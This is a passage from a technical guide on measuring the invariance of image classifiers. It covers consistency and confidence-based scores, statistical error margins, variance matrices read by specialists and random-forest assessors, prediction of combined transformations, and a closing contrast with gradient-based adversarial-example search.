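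In practice, errors are concentrated on difficult pictures, so the 1% calculation exaggerates how fast the score falls. If failures were independent, this network, which is right 75.4% of the time, would get about 0.02% of pictures right at all 31 angles, but it got 24.7%. Still, adding points to a grid can never raise worst-case accuracy, because each new point is another chance to fail. When the same researchers plotted the angles at which ImageNet networks failed, the failures for a single picture were often scattered across the range, with correct answers in between.

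A figure such as "85% worst-case accuracy under rotation" means little without the range of angles tested and the step between them, and two such figures are comparable only if both match. Average accuracy also depends on the range, but it depends little on the step once the step is small.

A less brittle option is to count the pictures that fail at no less than a chosen share of the grid points. With rotations and shifts of handwritten digits, about 10% of the pictures that the network had originally classified correctly failed at a fifth or more of the points. This number barely changes when the tester adds points between the existing ones. However, the tester has to choose the share, and that choice is arbitrary.

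### Effective Invariance

All the scores so far treat a label that wins narrowly like one that wins easily. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, proposed a score that also uses the model's confidence, meaning its highest softmax score. If p is the confidence on the original and p′ the confidence on the transformed picture, then

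Effective Invariance = √(p × p′) if the two labels agree, and 0 if they differ.

The tester averages this score over all the pictures. In the first section's example, a classifier gave the upright cat 0.90 for "cat" and the tilted cat 0.55, so its score for that pair is √(0.90 × 0.55) = 0.70. A classifier that gave "cat" 0.40 both times would score only 0.40, even though its confidence didn't change. Deng and colleagues intend this, since they count a model as highly invariant only if it is confident both times.

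"On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization" argues that the distance between a model's class scores before and after a transformation is a misleading measure of invariance when the scores are nearly level. Suppose a model gives three classes scores of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 for the original image, and 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33 after rotation. The distance is tiny, but the predicted label has changed from the first class to the second, so Effective Invariance is 0.

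Unjustified confidence can inflate this score. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten, for example, changes no label but pushes every confidence towards 1, so the score rises without any gain in invariance. The score can never exceed consistency, because confidence is at most 1. Reporting both shows how much of a low score comes from changed labels and how much from low confidence.

Deng and colleagues tested rotations of only 90°, 180° and 270°, so their results don't cover small tilts. The score correlates with accuracy across many models.

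### Using every class score

Kvinge and colleagues use the whole set of softmax scores. They first average the scores over all versions of a picture, then measure how far each version is from that average:

softmax deviation = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ KL(f(tⱼ(xᵢ)), f̂(xᵢ)).

Here f(tⱼ(xᵢ)) is the set of scores for one version and f̂(xᵢ) is the average set. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two sets of scores p and q is the sum over the classes of p × ln(p/q). It is zero if the sets are identical.

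In the tilted cat example, the model's scores were 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 for the upright version and 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 for the tilted one. The average of the two sets is 0.725, 0.235 and 0.040. The upright version diverges from this average by 0.101 and the tilted version by 0.072, so the deviation, which is the mean of the two divergences, is 0.087.

A lower score means the model is more invariant. The maximum score for n versions of a picture is ln n, which is 0.69 for two versions and 2.08 for eight, so results from different numbers of angles are hard to compare. The formula also ignores which class ranks first, so a large shift in the predicted probabilities that leaves the label unchanged can raise the score more than a small shift that changes it.

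This measure belongs to a family that also includes measures of equivariance. To measure equivariance, Kvinge and colleagues transform the reference output before comparing it. For a convolutional layer, for instance, they rotate the layer's output for an upright picture and compare it with the layer's output for the rotated picture.

### Looking inside the network

The same idea works on features, the list of numbers that the feature extractor produces. The tester averages the features of all versions of a picture, measures how far each version's features are from that average, and averages these distances. The tester then divides the result by M, the average distance between the features of different pictures.

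Dividing by M keeps the score from depending on the scale of the features, which is arbitrary. If every feature were multiplied by ten and the classifier divided by ten again, the model would behave exactly as before, but the raw distances would be ten times as large. M would also be ten times as large, so the score would not change. For example, if the rotated copies of a picture lie 2 units from their average and different pictures lie 10 units apart, the score is 2/10 = 0.2 before the multiplication and 20/100 = 0.2 after it.

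Kvinge and colleagues tried these measures on ten copies of an ordinary convolutional network and ten copies of one with rotation equivariance built in. They trained both on randomly rotated handwritten digits behind a circular mask, leaving out the 9s because they look like upside-down 6s. Every copy labelled over 98% of the test digits correctly. For each measurement, they used 50 pictures at eight angles 45° apart, because they had found that more pictures made little difference.

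The two designs were nearly equal in accuracy but differed in invariance. The networks with built-in equivariance did better on the softmax scores, and also on the features when the researchers measured straight-line distance. When they measured the angle between feature lists instead, the ordinary networks did better. Because the choice of distance can reverse a ranking, a tester should choose it before seeing the results.

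The untrained networks from the first section show most clearly why an invariance score shouldn't be used alone. Their output scores were the most invariant, but their features were much less invariant than those of either kind of trained network. The division by M probably explains part of the difference. A network that barely reacts to any picture has a small M, so its insensitivity doesn't improve its score.

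Even among networks that worked, the more accurate ones were sometimes less invariant. Kvinge and colleagues trained four network designs to classify ships in overhead photographs, five times from random weights and five times from weights already trained on ImageNet. The pretrained networks tended to be slightly more accurate, but their features were less invariant to rotation.

An invariance score should always appear with an accuracy figure for the same pictures, because the score alone can mislead. On ten equally common classes, a program that always answers "cat" has 100% consistency but 10% accuracy.

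These deviation measures apply to fewer transformations than the simple scores because they assume that the transformations form a group, which rules out resizing and changes of background.

### Scoring single units

Researchers scored the invariance of individual units long before modern image networks. Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, said that a unit "fires" when its value passes a threshold, and set each threshold so that the unit fired for 1% of random inputs. They then found the inputs that excited the unit most and measured how often it still fired for transformed versions of them. The score is

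S = L / G,

where L is the firing rate on the transformed versions and G the rate on random inputs. A unit that fires for 40% of the transformed versions scores 0.40 / 0.01 = 40. A unit that is always on has L = 1 and G = 1, and scores only 1. Dividing by G thus guards against insensitivity, much as dividing by M does.

Neighbouring video frames served as the transformed inputs, so the test could include rotations in depth. A network's score was the average over its best-scoring units, because a network may need only some of its units to be invariant to any one transformation.

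In *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023), Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues point out that nobody has justified the 1% threshold or offered a way to decide how many units to average. They also doubt that "firing" means much in current networks, and propose measures based on how much each unit's value varies.

Researchers have continued to work on internal scores because a model can give stable labels for a bad reason. For example, a classifier that recognises boats by the water around them may be perfectly consistent. *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) gives each layer two scores from 0 to 1. The first measures whether information about a picture's layout survives a transformation in any form, and the second measures whether it also stays in the same place. Lin, Farrahi and Cai tested ResNet-18, a standard network, on pictures with small random rotations, shifts and changes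 of size. The first score was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth, while the second rose from about 0.11 to 0.34.

In a separate comparison, training on transformed copies raised the deepest layer's second score from about 0.28 to 0.41. Results like this help a developer decide which part of a network to change, but the labels matter more when deciding whether to use the model.

### The margin of error

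A different sample of pictures would have given a somewhat different score. If a model labels a share p of m pictures correctly, the 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 - p)/m).

For 90% on 1,000 pictures, this is 90% ± 1.9 percentage points. On 100 pictures it is ± 5.9.

The formula also works for worst-case accuracy, where each picture either passes or fails. It does not work for average accuracy if the tester counts every answer as a separate picture. With 1,000 pictures at 31 angles, the result would be ± 0.3 points. This is far too narrow, because 31 copies of one cat provide much less information than 31 different cats. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a paper on testing language models, addresses a similar problem, in which several questions share one passage of text. It reports that standard errors that account for such clusters can be over three times as large as those that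 don't.

For an invariance test, the remedy is to calculate each picture's share of correct answers, then divide the standard deviation of those shares by √m, where m is the number of pictures. In the ten-picture example, Model A has nine pictures at 100% and one at 0%, which gives a standard error of 10 points. Model B has five at 100% and five at 80%, which gives 3.3 points. Both models have the same average accuracy, but Model A's average is three times as uncertain because it depends on whether the sample includes a picture like number 3.

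These formulas are unreliable for small samples, and the full title of *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) puts the limit at "a few hundred datapoints". If a model gets 20 pictures out of 20 right, the simple formula gives 100% ± 0, which is absurd. The Wilson interval, which *CogniLoad* (2025) uses for a language-model benchmark, behaves better:

(p + z²/2m ± z √((p(1 - p) + z²/4m)/m)) / (1 + z²/m),

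with z = 1.96 for 95%. For 20 out of 20 it runs from 84% to 100%. For the worst-case accuracies in the ten-picture example, it runs from 60% to 98% for Model A and from 24% to 76% for Model B. These overlap, so ten pictures are enough to illustrate the scores but too few to settle which model is better.

None of these intervals covers the angles that the tester left out.

### Comparing the same pictures before and after

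Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 upright pictures correctly, and 870 when the same pictures are turned by 15°. If the tester treats these as two unrelated samples, the drop in accuracy is 3.0 ± 2.8 percentage points, barely distinguishable from zero.

But they are the same pictures, and only those whose result changed carry information about the drop. Say b pictures went from right to wrong and c from wrong to right. The drop is (b - c)/m, and its standard error is

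√(b + c - (b - c)²/m) / m.

With b = 50 and c = 20, the drop is 3.0 ± 1.6 points. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that pairing narrows the interval when results on the same items are positively correlated. They nearly always are here, because a picture that is easy upright is usually easy when tilted. Publishing b and c separately also shows that rotation changed the result on 70 pictures, which can't be seen from the three-point drop alone.

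A tester can use the same arithmetic to plan the test. Chowdhury and colleagues first decided on the smallest change worth detecting, then used a small pilot sample to calculate how many objects they needed for an 80% chance of detecting it. They kept the pilot objects out of the main test. If the model's answers switch between right and wrong on about 7% of pictures, a tester needs roughly 1,400 pictures for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point drop in accuracy.

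### Many angles at once

Testing a model at 30 nonzero angles involves 30 comparisons with the upright pictures. If rotation had no effect, each comparison would still have a 5% chance of looking significant at the usual level. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 79%.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, giving 0.17% for each of the 30. Chowdhury and colleagues used it to compare five strengths of a change. There were ten pairs, so they required 0.5% for each, and they looked at the pairs only if an overall test had already found a difference. The correction is stricter than necessary for neighbouring angles, because a model that fails at 14° will often fail at 15° as well. A tester who needs only one verdict can avoid the problem by choosing one score for the whole range in advance.

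Picking out the worst angle afterwards is a related mistake. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% at all 31 angles. With 1,000 pictures and independent errors, the lowest of the 31 measured values will typically be about 88% by chance. If one angle looks bad, the tester should measure it again on new pictures before trying to explain it.

### Results by class

An overall score can hide a class that fails badly. If nine of ten equally common classes are at 94.4% and the tenth is at 50%, the average is 90%. The tester should therefore report each class separately. However, 1,000 pictures spread evenly over ten classes leave only 100 for each, and the margin of error for a class at 90% grows to about 6 points. Looking for the worst of many classes also risks the same false alarms as looking for the worst of many angles.

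Classes of objects that look the same when rotated inflate the score, because rotation can't make the model fail on them. Chowdhury and colleagues left out bottles, vases and cones, which look almost the same after rotation about their vertical axis. In photographs, plates and balls seen face-on cause the same problem. If three of ten classes are round and always correct, a model that gets only half of the other pictures right still scores 65%.

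Results also vary between training runs, which matters if the claim is about a way of training rather than a single finished model. Chowdhury and colleagues trained their networks three times from different random starting points, and the network with the best accuracy on damaged point clouds was PointMLP in one run and PointNet++ in the other two. More test examples would not have removed that disagreement, because it comes from the training.

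## Examining results across a whole range of transformations

A score such as worst-case accuracy reduces the results at 31 angles to one number, so it can't show which angles the model fails at. Liao warns of this problem in invariance testing with a statistical example, Anscombe's quartet, whose four small sets of points share the same averages, spreads and correlation but look completely different on a graph. A single score also can't show whether the feature extractor or the final classifier is at fault.

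Liao and colleagues found a similar case among real networks. They tested twelve networks of one standard design, VGG13, trained to sort the small CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. Under rotations from -15° to 15° in steps of 1°, the networks' worst-case accuracies all lay between 64.3% and 68.0%. Yet three specialists who looked at the results in more detail judged only five of the networks invariant. They accepted network 2, which had a worst-case accuracy of 68.0%, but rejected network 73, which had 67.5% and was more accurate than network 2 on upright pictures (91.5% against 88.0%). The researchers had deliberately mislabelled some of network 73's training pictures.

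### Building a variance matrix

The specialists looked at variance matrices, which are grids showing how much a model's response differs between each pair of transformations in a family.

To build one, the tester first chooses where in the network to measure and how to reduce the measurement to one number per picture. The simplest choice is the model's confidence. Liao and colleagues also used the largest and the average value in each of the last two convolutional layers. One of their specialists checked an inner layer to make sure the invariance didn't come only from the network's final step.

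Next, the tester runs every version of every picture through the model and, for each pair of transformations, subtracts one response from the other. Finally, the tester combines the differences over all the pictures by taking their root mean square:

δ(a, b) = √( (1/m) Σᵢ [r(i, a) - r(i, b)]² ).

Here r(i, a) is the response to picture i under transformation a, and m is the number of pictures.

Suppose a classifier's confidence that a picture shows a cat is 0.6 when the picture is rotated by -15°, 0.9 at 0° and 0.7 at 15°. With only one picture, the root mean square difference between two angles is the size of the difference in confidence, so the matrix is as follows.

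| | -15° | 0° | 15° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0° | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| -15° | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The diagonal cells are zero because they compare each angle with itself. The other cells come in equal pairs because the difference between two angles is the same in either order. Turning the picture to -15° changes the confidence more than turning it to 15° does (0.3 against 0.2), so one direction is harder for this model. The two tilted pictures are 30° apart but differ by only 0.1. The model's confidence evidently depends more on whether the cat is tilted than on how far or which way. A test that compares each tilted picture only with the upright one would not show this.

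Adding a second picture with confidences of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4 changes the cell for -15° and 0° to √((0.3² + 0²)/2) = 0.21, the cell for 0° and 15° to 0.32, and the cell for the two tilts to 0.29. Squaring stops a rise in one picture's confidence from cancelling a fall in another's. It also gives large changes extra weight. If one picture in a hundred changes by 1 and the rest don't change, the plain average is 0.01 but the root mean square is 0.1.

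Pairing each of 31 angles with every angle in the family gives a table of 961 cells, of which 465 are distinct comparisons. The model still runs only 31 times per picture, because each comparison just subtracts one output from another.

Liao and colleagues also derive a statistical meaning for the cells. If the responses have the same average and the same variance V at both angles, then

δ² = 2V(1 - ρ),

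where ρ is the correlation between the responses at the two angles. With a standard deviation of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.8, δ is √(2 × 0.04 × 0.2) = 0.13. A small cell therefore means that the pictures with high confidence at one angle also have high confidence at the other. The assumption fails if tilting lowers the model's confidence on every picture, in which case the drop makes the cell larger still.

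A matrix of confidences can miss a change in the predicted label. If a model is 0.9 confident that the upright picture shows a cat and 0.9 confident that the tilted one shows a dog, the difference is zero. The always-"cat" program also gets a perfect matrix of zeros. A tester can catch the change from "cat" to "dog" by using a different response, 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The square of each cell is then the share of pictures that the model gets right at one of the two angles and wrong at the other.

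Such a matrix distinguishes the two models in the ten-picture example, even though they were equally accurate at every angle. Model A got the same picture wrong every time, so its matrix contains only zeros. Model B got a different picture wrong at each angle, so its results at any two angles differ on two pictures in ten, and every cell off the diagonal is √0.2 ≈ 0.45.

### Reading the patterns

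Liao and colleagues draw the matrix as a coloured image, from dark blue for small differences to yellow for large ones. They describe several patterns.

| Pattern | Appearance | Possible meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | Differences grow from the diagonal towards the two far corners, where the extremes meet | The expected result: the further apart two angles are, the more the response changes |
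| Fast or slow growth | The colour changes quickly or slowly away from the diagonal | The model is more or less sensitive to the change |
| Partition | One part of the range looks unlike the rest | Positive and negative changes, such as brightening and darkening, affect the model differently |
| Dots | Bright spots in the middle of the four edges | Both extremes differ more from the unchanged picture than from each other |
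| Abrupt transition | A sudden stripe or jump | One transformation has an unusual effect, or the model can't handle certain inputs |

The cat matrix above is a tiny example of the dot pattern.

These interpretations are tentative, since a fault in the test can produce the same pattern as a fault in the model. For example, interpolation blurs every rotated picture but leaves the unrotated one sharp. If the model is sensitive to that blur, the row and column for 0° should stand out as a cross. The controls for blur and black corners described earlier can show whether the rendering caused the pattern.

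A few test pictures can also distort a matrix. In some networks trained on batches of only eight pictures, a handful of test pictures produced extreme internal values, which made the matrix jagged. It became smooth when the researchers removed those pictures. The networks had labelled all of the removed pictures correctly, though with an average confidence of only about 0.23, so the problem would not have shown up in an accuracy score.

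A matrix computed from too few pictures looks rougher than it should. For one network under rotation, going from 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures to all 10,000 barely changed the average confidence difference, from 0.085 to 0.088, but cut a measure of asymmetry from 0.074 to 0.029. A thousand pictures were enough to estimate how much that network varied, but not to judge asymmetry. A tester can check whether a pattern comes from having too few pictures by splitting them into two halves and seeing whether it appears in both.

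### Training a second model to read them

Specialists are expensive, and a developer may want to test dozens of versions of a model. Liao and colleagues therefore trained other models, called assessors, to evaluate the tested model from its test results.

They built 600 small networks as examples. Some used the VGG13 architecture and were trained on CIFAR-10, while others used a smaller architecture and were trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The networks differed in their training settings, in the transformed copies included in their training data, and in deliberate faults such as random labels or test images in the training set. Three specialists labelled networks "invariant" or "variant", and the majority vote determined the label.

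Cohen's kappa measures how far two people agree beyond chance. If two people each call half the networks invariant, they will agree on 50% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.9 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.8. Kappa was between 0.76 and 0.82 for the three pairs of specialists.

Each network had five matrices, one for confidence and two for each of the last two convolutional layers. The researchers reduced each matrix to 16 numbers, which made 80 features per network. The features include the average difference, the share of cells above 0.15, the steepness of growth in each direction, and the asymmetry between positive and negative changes.

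The best assessor was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer. Each tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the asymmetry exceeds some value. As a baseline, the researchers used the worst-case score alone, with the cut-off that best separated the two labels. Each of the four tests used 150 networks, and the researchers always scored an assessor on networks left out of its training. The table gives the share of networks on which each method matched the specialists' majority label. The last column gives the share a program would match by always choosing the more common label.

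| Test | Random forest | Single decision tree | Linear regression | Worst-case baseline | Commoner label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 84.7% | 75.5% | 76.7% | 56% |
| Rotation, MNIST | 87.7% | 82.9% | 68.3% | 83.3% | 57% |
| Brightness, CIFAR-10 | 91.4% | 84.0% | 72.7% | 79.3% | 52% |
| Scaling, CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | 91.3% | 78.8% | 78.7% | 63% |

On CIFAR-10, the forest beat the baseline by 12 to 16 percentage points. On MNIST, the gain was only about four points (six or seven networks out of 150), and a single decision tree did slightly worse than the baseline. Liao and colleagues don't know whether the weaker results on MNIST come from the digits, the smaller design or the assessor's training. Linear regression used the same 80 features as the forest but did no better than the baseline, so the features alone don't explain the forest's success.

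The baseline also did much better on all 450 VGG13 networks, where variant networks outnumber invariant ones. It scored 92% to 93% there, while the forest scored 97% to 99%.

### What the assessor's accuracy measures

An accuracy of 91% means that the assessor agreed with the majority of the specialists on 91% of the networks. This is good evidence that software can do the specialists' job, at least for networks like those in the collection. The forest did equally well when the researchers built its training matrices from one half of the test pictures and its test matrices from the other half. However, the rotation assessor for VGG13 networks was trained only on other VGG13 networks, so someone testing a different design would have to build a new collection and have specialists label it.

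The accuracy figures give much less support to the larger claim that variance matrices show a model's invariance better than a formula does. The specialists chose their labels after looking at the same matrices, which gives an assessor that uses the matrices an advantage in predicting those labels over a baseline that uses one number.

The specialists also had each network's training record. Their guideline allowed the label "invariant" only if the network had trained on transformations covering the whole tested range, its training curves looked healthy, its matrices looked normal and its training had no serious fault. Among the twelve networks with similar worst-case accuracy, the rule "invariant if it trained on rotations of at least 15° either way" matches the specialists' labels for ten without using the matrices. One of the two exceptions had trained for only three passes through the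 data, and the other had extreme values.

The labels therefore partly describe how each network was trained. The assessor never had the training records, so it must have detected traces of poor training in the matrices. This could help someone who has bought a model and doesn't know its history. But if a network trained on a narrow range of rotations still performs well on a wider one, the specialists would probably label it "variant" anyway, and an accurate assessor would repeat their mistake.

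The paper does not compare the assessor's verdicts with independent evidence, such as the networks' errors on photographs taken with a physically tilted camera. That comparison would be a stronger test. If the verdicts predicted those errors better than worst-case accuracy did, the claim would hold.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, ran a check of this kind on a simpler summary. For each picture that a classifier labelled correctly, they averaged the probability it gave to the true class over several software-altered versions. They then photographed the pictures displayed on a screen and printed on paper. Across 44 classifiers, the fifth of the pictures with the lowest averages contained 67% of the failures on mild screen photographs and 45% of those on mild print photographs. When the pictures were ranked by the classifier's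 confidence on the unaltered versions instead, the lowest fifth contained 58% and 36%. Using the altered versions therefore improved the prediction of real failures only moderately. The method also keeps each picture's results separate, whereas a variance matrix averages over all the pictures and can't show which ones to examine.

### Changes with no natural order

A variance matrix needs a family of transformations with an order, such as rotations by increasing angles. Backgrounds such as a beach, a kitchen and a car park have no obvious order. An early version of a study on changed backgrounds, by Liao, Zhang and Chen (2022), illustrates the problem, because listing the same backgrounds in a different order changes the matrix's pattern even though the model's answers stay the same.

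*Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity* (Liao and Chen, 2025) orders the backgrounds by how closely they relate to the original picture. A scene-recognition program first lists keywords for the picture, such as "sky" and "tree". Many pictures yield fewer than three keywords, so Liao and Chen extend the list with a network of associations between words. The strength of an association is the share of scenes with one keyword that also have the other. If 100 scenes contain a tree, 200 contain sky and 60 contain both, the link from tree to sky is 0.6 and the link from sky to tree is 0.3. Keywords further out in the network are less closely related to the picture.

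The researchers used the keywords to find 32 background scenes for each picture in a collection of 20,000, then cut out the object and pasted it into each scene. They avoided image generators because one added fish to the sea and insects to flowers, and fish and insects were among the nine kinds of object the tested networks had learned to recognise.

A set of image-similarity models then measures how far each new picture is from the original. These distances replace angles on the two axes of the matrix. Because the distances are unevenly spaced, the software fills a regular grid by averaging nearby points, giving closer points more weight.

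Liao and Chen tested 250 networks this way, and three specialists graded each one as invariant, borderline or not invariant. Four of the networks had the same accuracy and worst-case accuracy, but the specialists graded one as invariant, one as borderline and two as not invariant. One of those two gave wrong answers with high confidence and seemed to depend on the background. A random forest matched the majority grade for about 80% of the networks, while worst-case accuracy alone matched it for 64% in the 2022 version. These figures have the same weakness as those for rotation, since the specialists graded the networks by looking at the matrices.

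The 32 scenes are hard to choose. Scenes picked at random vary widely, but the pattern then changes from one run of the test to the next, while scenes very close to the original give steady patterns but test little. The researchers measured variety by neuron coverage, which is the share of a network's units that the test pictures activate. They measured steadiness by the specialists' agreement, using a version of kappa for three people.

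| How the scenes were chosen | Neuron coverage | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.681 | 0.384 |
| Nearest to the original | 0.133 | 0.906 |
| At spaced distances | 0.667 | 0.531 |
| By keywords from CLIP, a model that links images and text | 0.591 | 0.640 |
| By keywords from the association network | 0.652 | 0.649 |

Liao and Chen combine the two columns into one score, and their association network ranks first on it. Weighting coverage and agreement equally is hard to justify because they are different kinds of quantity. The table still provides good evidence against using purely random backgrounds or only the nearest ones.

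It remains unclear whether the "distance" between an object and a background is a single quantity. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted objects into backgrounds taken from photographs of other objects and ordered the pairs by how differently ten trained classifiers represent the two object classes. All 35 models they tested became less accurate as the distance grew, losing about 9 to 19 percentage points between the closest and the most distant pairs. The decline also appeared when they measured distance with several independently trained image models.

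But when Bersch and colleagues used distances based on word meanings or on a dictionary-like hierarchy of concepts, the curves had different shapes. For some individual backgrounds, accuracy instead rose as the object became less related to the scene. A smooth pattern in a background test may therefore depend as much on the measure of distance as on the model. Ideally, the tester should repeat the test with another measure.

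Pasting, like rotation, has side effects. Bersch and colleagues warn against attributing the whole drop from the original photographs to distance, because even in the closest pairs the object has been rescaled and the software has left traces where it inserted it. A simple control is to cut out the object and paste it back into its own background.

### Several changes at once

In practice, a camera may tilt as the light fades, and a model that passes a test of each change separately can still fail when both happen together. But testing every combination soon takes a lot of computation, as with the 3,111 versions of each picture used for rotation and brightness.

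The tester can start by using fewer values. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TESTIFAI*, describe a tool that gives each change six levels of severity, from 0 (no change) to 5. Three changes then make 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations, or "tests":

- 1 with no change at all
- 15 with one change (3 changes × 5 levels)
- 75 with two changes (3 pairs × 25 combinations of levels)
- 125 with all three changes.

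If the order of the changes matters, as it may when one of them clips bright pixels, there are 916 tests. With 10,000 pictures, even the 216 tests that ignore order require 2.16 million runs of the model.

Software testers reduce the number of combinations they have to test by using a covering array, a short list of tests that includes every pair of settings at least once. For three transformations at six levels each, 36 of the 216 possible combinations are enough. A covering array can find failures with few tests, but it leaves the other 180 combinations untested and gives no estimate of their results.

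TestifAI instead runs the 91 tests with two changes or fewer and predicts the other 125. The simplest prediction assumes the changes act independently. Suppose a model labels 90% of pictures correctly under the first change alone, 80% under the second and 70% under the third. The predicted accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% for the first two together, and 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% for all three.

The tester can check the independence assumption on the 75 pairs, which TestifAI runs anyway. If independence predicts 72% for a pair and the model gets 68% of 1,000 pictures right, the gap is 2.8 standard errors. Arif and colleagues use a chi-squared test, which adds up the squares of such gaps over all the combinations checked. The squared gap in this example is 7.9, while under independence each should average about 1.

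The multiplication rule overcounts the mistakes a model makes on unaltered pictures, because it includes them once for every change. One model in the study has an accuracy of 82.2% on unaltered pictures. If three changes were completely harmless, it would still score 82.2% under all three together, but the rule would give 0.822³, or 56%. Dividing each score by the accuracy on unaltered pictures before multiplying them, and then multiplying the product by that accuracy, corrects the error.

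### Predicting the combinations nobody ran

Real changes often interact, so TestifAI makes its predictions with a random forest. Each training example consists of the severity levels applied to one picture and whether the model got that picture right. The forest learns how the chance of a correct answer depends on the levels, using tests with at most two changes. It can then estimate the accuracy for a combination of three changes, such as (2, 4, 2).

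TestifAI also saves time on the tests it does run by working through the pictures in batches of 100 and stopping once the accuracy estimate has changed by less than half a percentage point over the last few batches. However, a steady estimate can still be imprecise. At 90% accuracy, 400 pictures leave a margin of error of about three percentage points, even if the estimate barely changed over the last three batches.

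Arif and colleagues tried the tool on five models. They used the first three changes in each row of the table below for the tests with 216 combinations, and added the fourth for an experiment with 1,296.

| Task | Model | Changes | Accuracy before any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | LeNet-5 | Brightness, zoom, motion blur, shear | 98.4% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | WideResNet-28-10 | Shot noise, brightness, JPEG compression, contrast | 94.7% |
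| Objects in driving scenes | YOLOv11 | Shift, scale, contrast, brightness | 82.2% |
| German traffic signs | CNN-SE | Darkening, video-codec errors, blur, exposure | 97.6% |
| Pairs of questions with the same meaning | RoBERTa | Synonyms, typos, contractions, punctuation | 91.2% |

None of the five includes rotation, so the results are only indirect evidence about combinations of tilt with other changes.

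The researchers also ran every combination in full to check the predictions. The predictions were usually close when averaged over groups of combinations, with a reported overall error below 7%. Skipping the tests that combined three changes reduced the number of runs by 58%. Early stopping increased that reduction to between 62% and 83% on four of the five tasks and made no difference on the fifth.

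The saving is larger with four changes. Only 171 of the 1,296 combinations (13%) involve two changes or fewer, and the forest's average error was about as small as with three changes. A forest trained on the simplest combinations first made better predictions than one trained on the same number of combinations picked at random.

### Where the predictions go wrong

The average error may hide larger errors for single combinations. More than 90% of the predictions were within ten percentage points of the truth, but that figure covers all 216 combinations, including the 91 used to train the forest. If all the errors of more than ten points were among the other 125 combinations, they could affect up to one in six of them.

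The least reliable region is where all three changes are at level 3 or above. It contains 27 combinations, and TestifAI runs none of them. Even averaged over the whole region, the error reached 10.9 percentage points on one task.

One likely reason is that a random forest predicts by averaging results in its training data, so it can't predict an accuracy lower than the lowest one there. Suppose the model's accuracy stays at 40% or better under every pair of severe changes but falls to 20% under all three together. A forest that wasn't trained on all three together can't predict less than 40%, so it will make the model look safer than it is in the conditions that worry a tester most.

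Arif and colleagues found that adding some tests with three changes improved the predictions. A tester who can run only a few more tests could sensibly choose combinations from the severe corner, such as (3, 3, 3), (5, 3, 5) and (5, 5, 5), and compare the results with the forest's estimates. If they differ by more than the tester can accept, the whole corner needs direct testing. Someone should also look at the pictures, because three strong changes together may make them unrecognisable to a person.

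TestifAI also predicts only average accuracy. The forest takes only the severity levels as input, not the individual picture, so it can estimate that the model will classify 70% of pictures correctly under one combination, but not whether the model will classify the same 70% correctly under the next. Worst-case accuracy over all 216 combinations depends on that overlap, so the tester still has to run every combination on the same pictures to measure it.

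## How invariance testing differs from adversarial-example search

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually very slightly, to make a model get it wrong. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, trace the idea to 2004, when researchers got past simple spam filters by editing the emails' text. The term dates from about 2014, when others found that surprisingly small changes could fool neural networks. Searching for such inputs and invariance testing both involve changing an input and checking the model's answer, but a good result in one is weak evidence of a good result in the other.

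### How a gradient attack works

An attacker has a goal, such as making the model give any wrong label, and a limit that keeps the altered picture looking like the original. The limit, written ε, usually applies to an ℓp norm, which measures the difference between the two pictures. The ℓ0 norm counts the pixels that changed, ℓ2 is the straight-line distance between the two lists of pixel values, and ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value. For the small photographs in CIFAR-10, *SORA* (2026) uses an ε of 8/255, so each value may change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

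To find a harmful change within that limit, the attacker uses the model's loss, L, a number that rises as the model gives the correct label a lower score. The gradient, ∇L, lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. The simplest attack takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L).

The sign is +1 where the slope is positive and -1 where it is negative, so every value moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Suppose three pixel values are 100, 150 and 200, their slopes are 0.02, -0.01 and 0.03, and ε is 8. The new values are 108, 142 and 208, and the loss rises by about 8 × (0.02 + 0.01 + 0.03) = 0.48.

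A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so many tiny effects can add up. If every slope had a size of 0.001, moving each value by 8 in the direction that raises the loss would raise it by about 25. Moving each value by 8 up or down at random would typically change the loss by only 0.4, because most of the effects would cancel. Following the gradient is therefore about 55 times (the square root of 3,072) as effective as random noise of the same size.

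The gradient changes as the image changes, so stronger attacks take many smaller steps. After each step, they recalculate the gradient and bring any pixel value that has moved more than ε from the original back within that limit. This method is called projected gradient descent, although the attack uses it to increase the loss. In *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), ten steps with a limit of 4/255 cut CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.1% to zero.

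### What the two methods look for

| | Adversarial-example search | Invariance testing |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does a failure exist within the limit? | How does the model's behaviour vary across the range? |
| Space searched | Every pixel value | Usually one to three parameters, such as an angle |
| Access | Usually the model's gradients | Usually just its answers |
| Output | A failing input | A profile, such as accuracy at each angle |
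| Meaning of a pass | This search found no failure | The model did well enough at the tested points |

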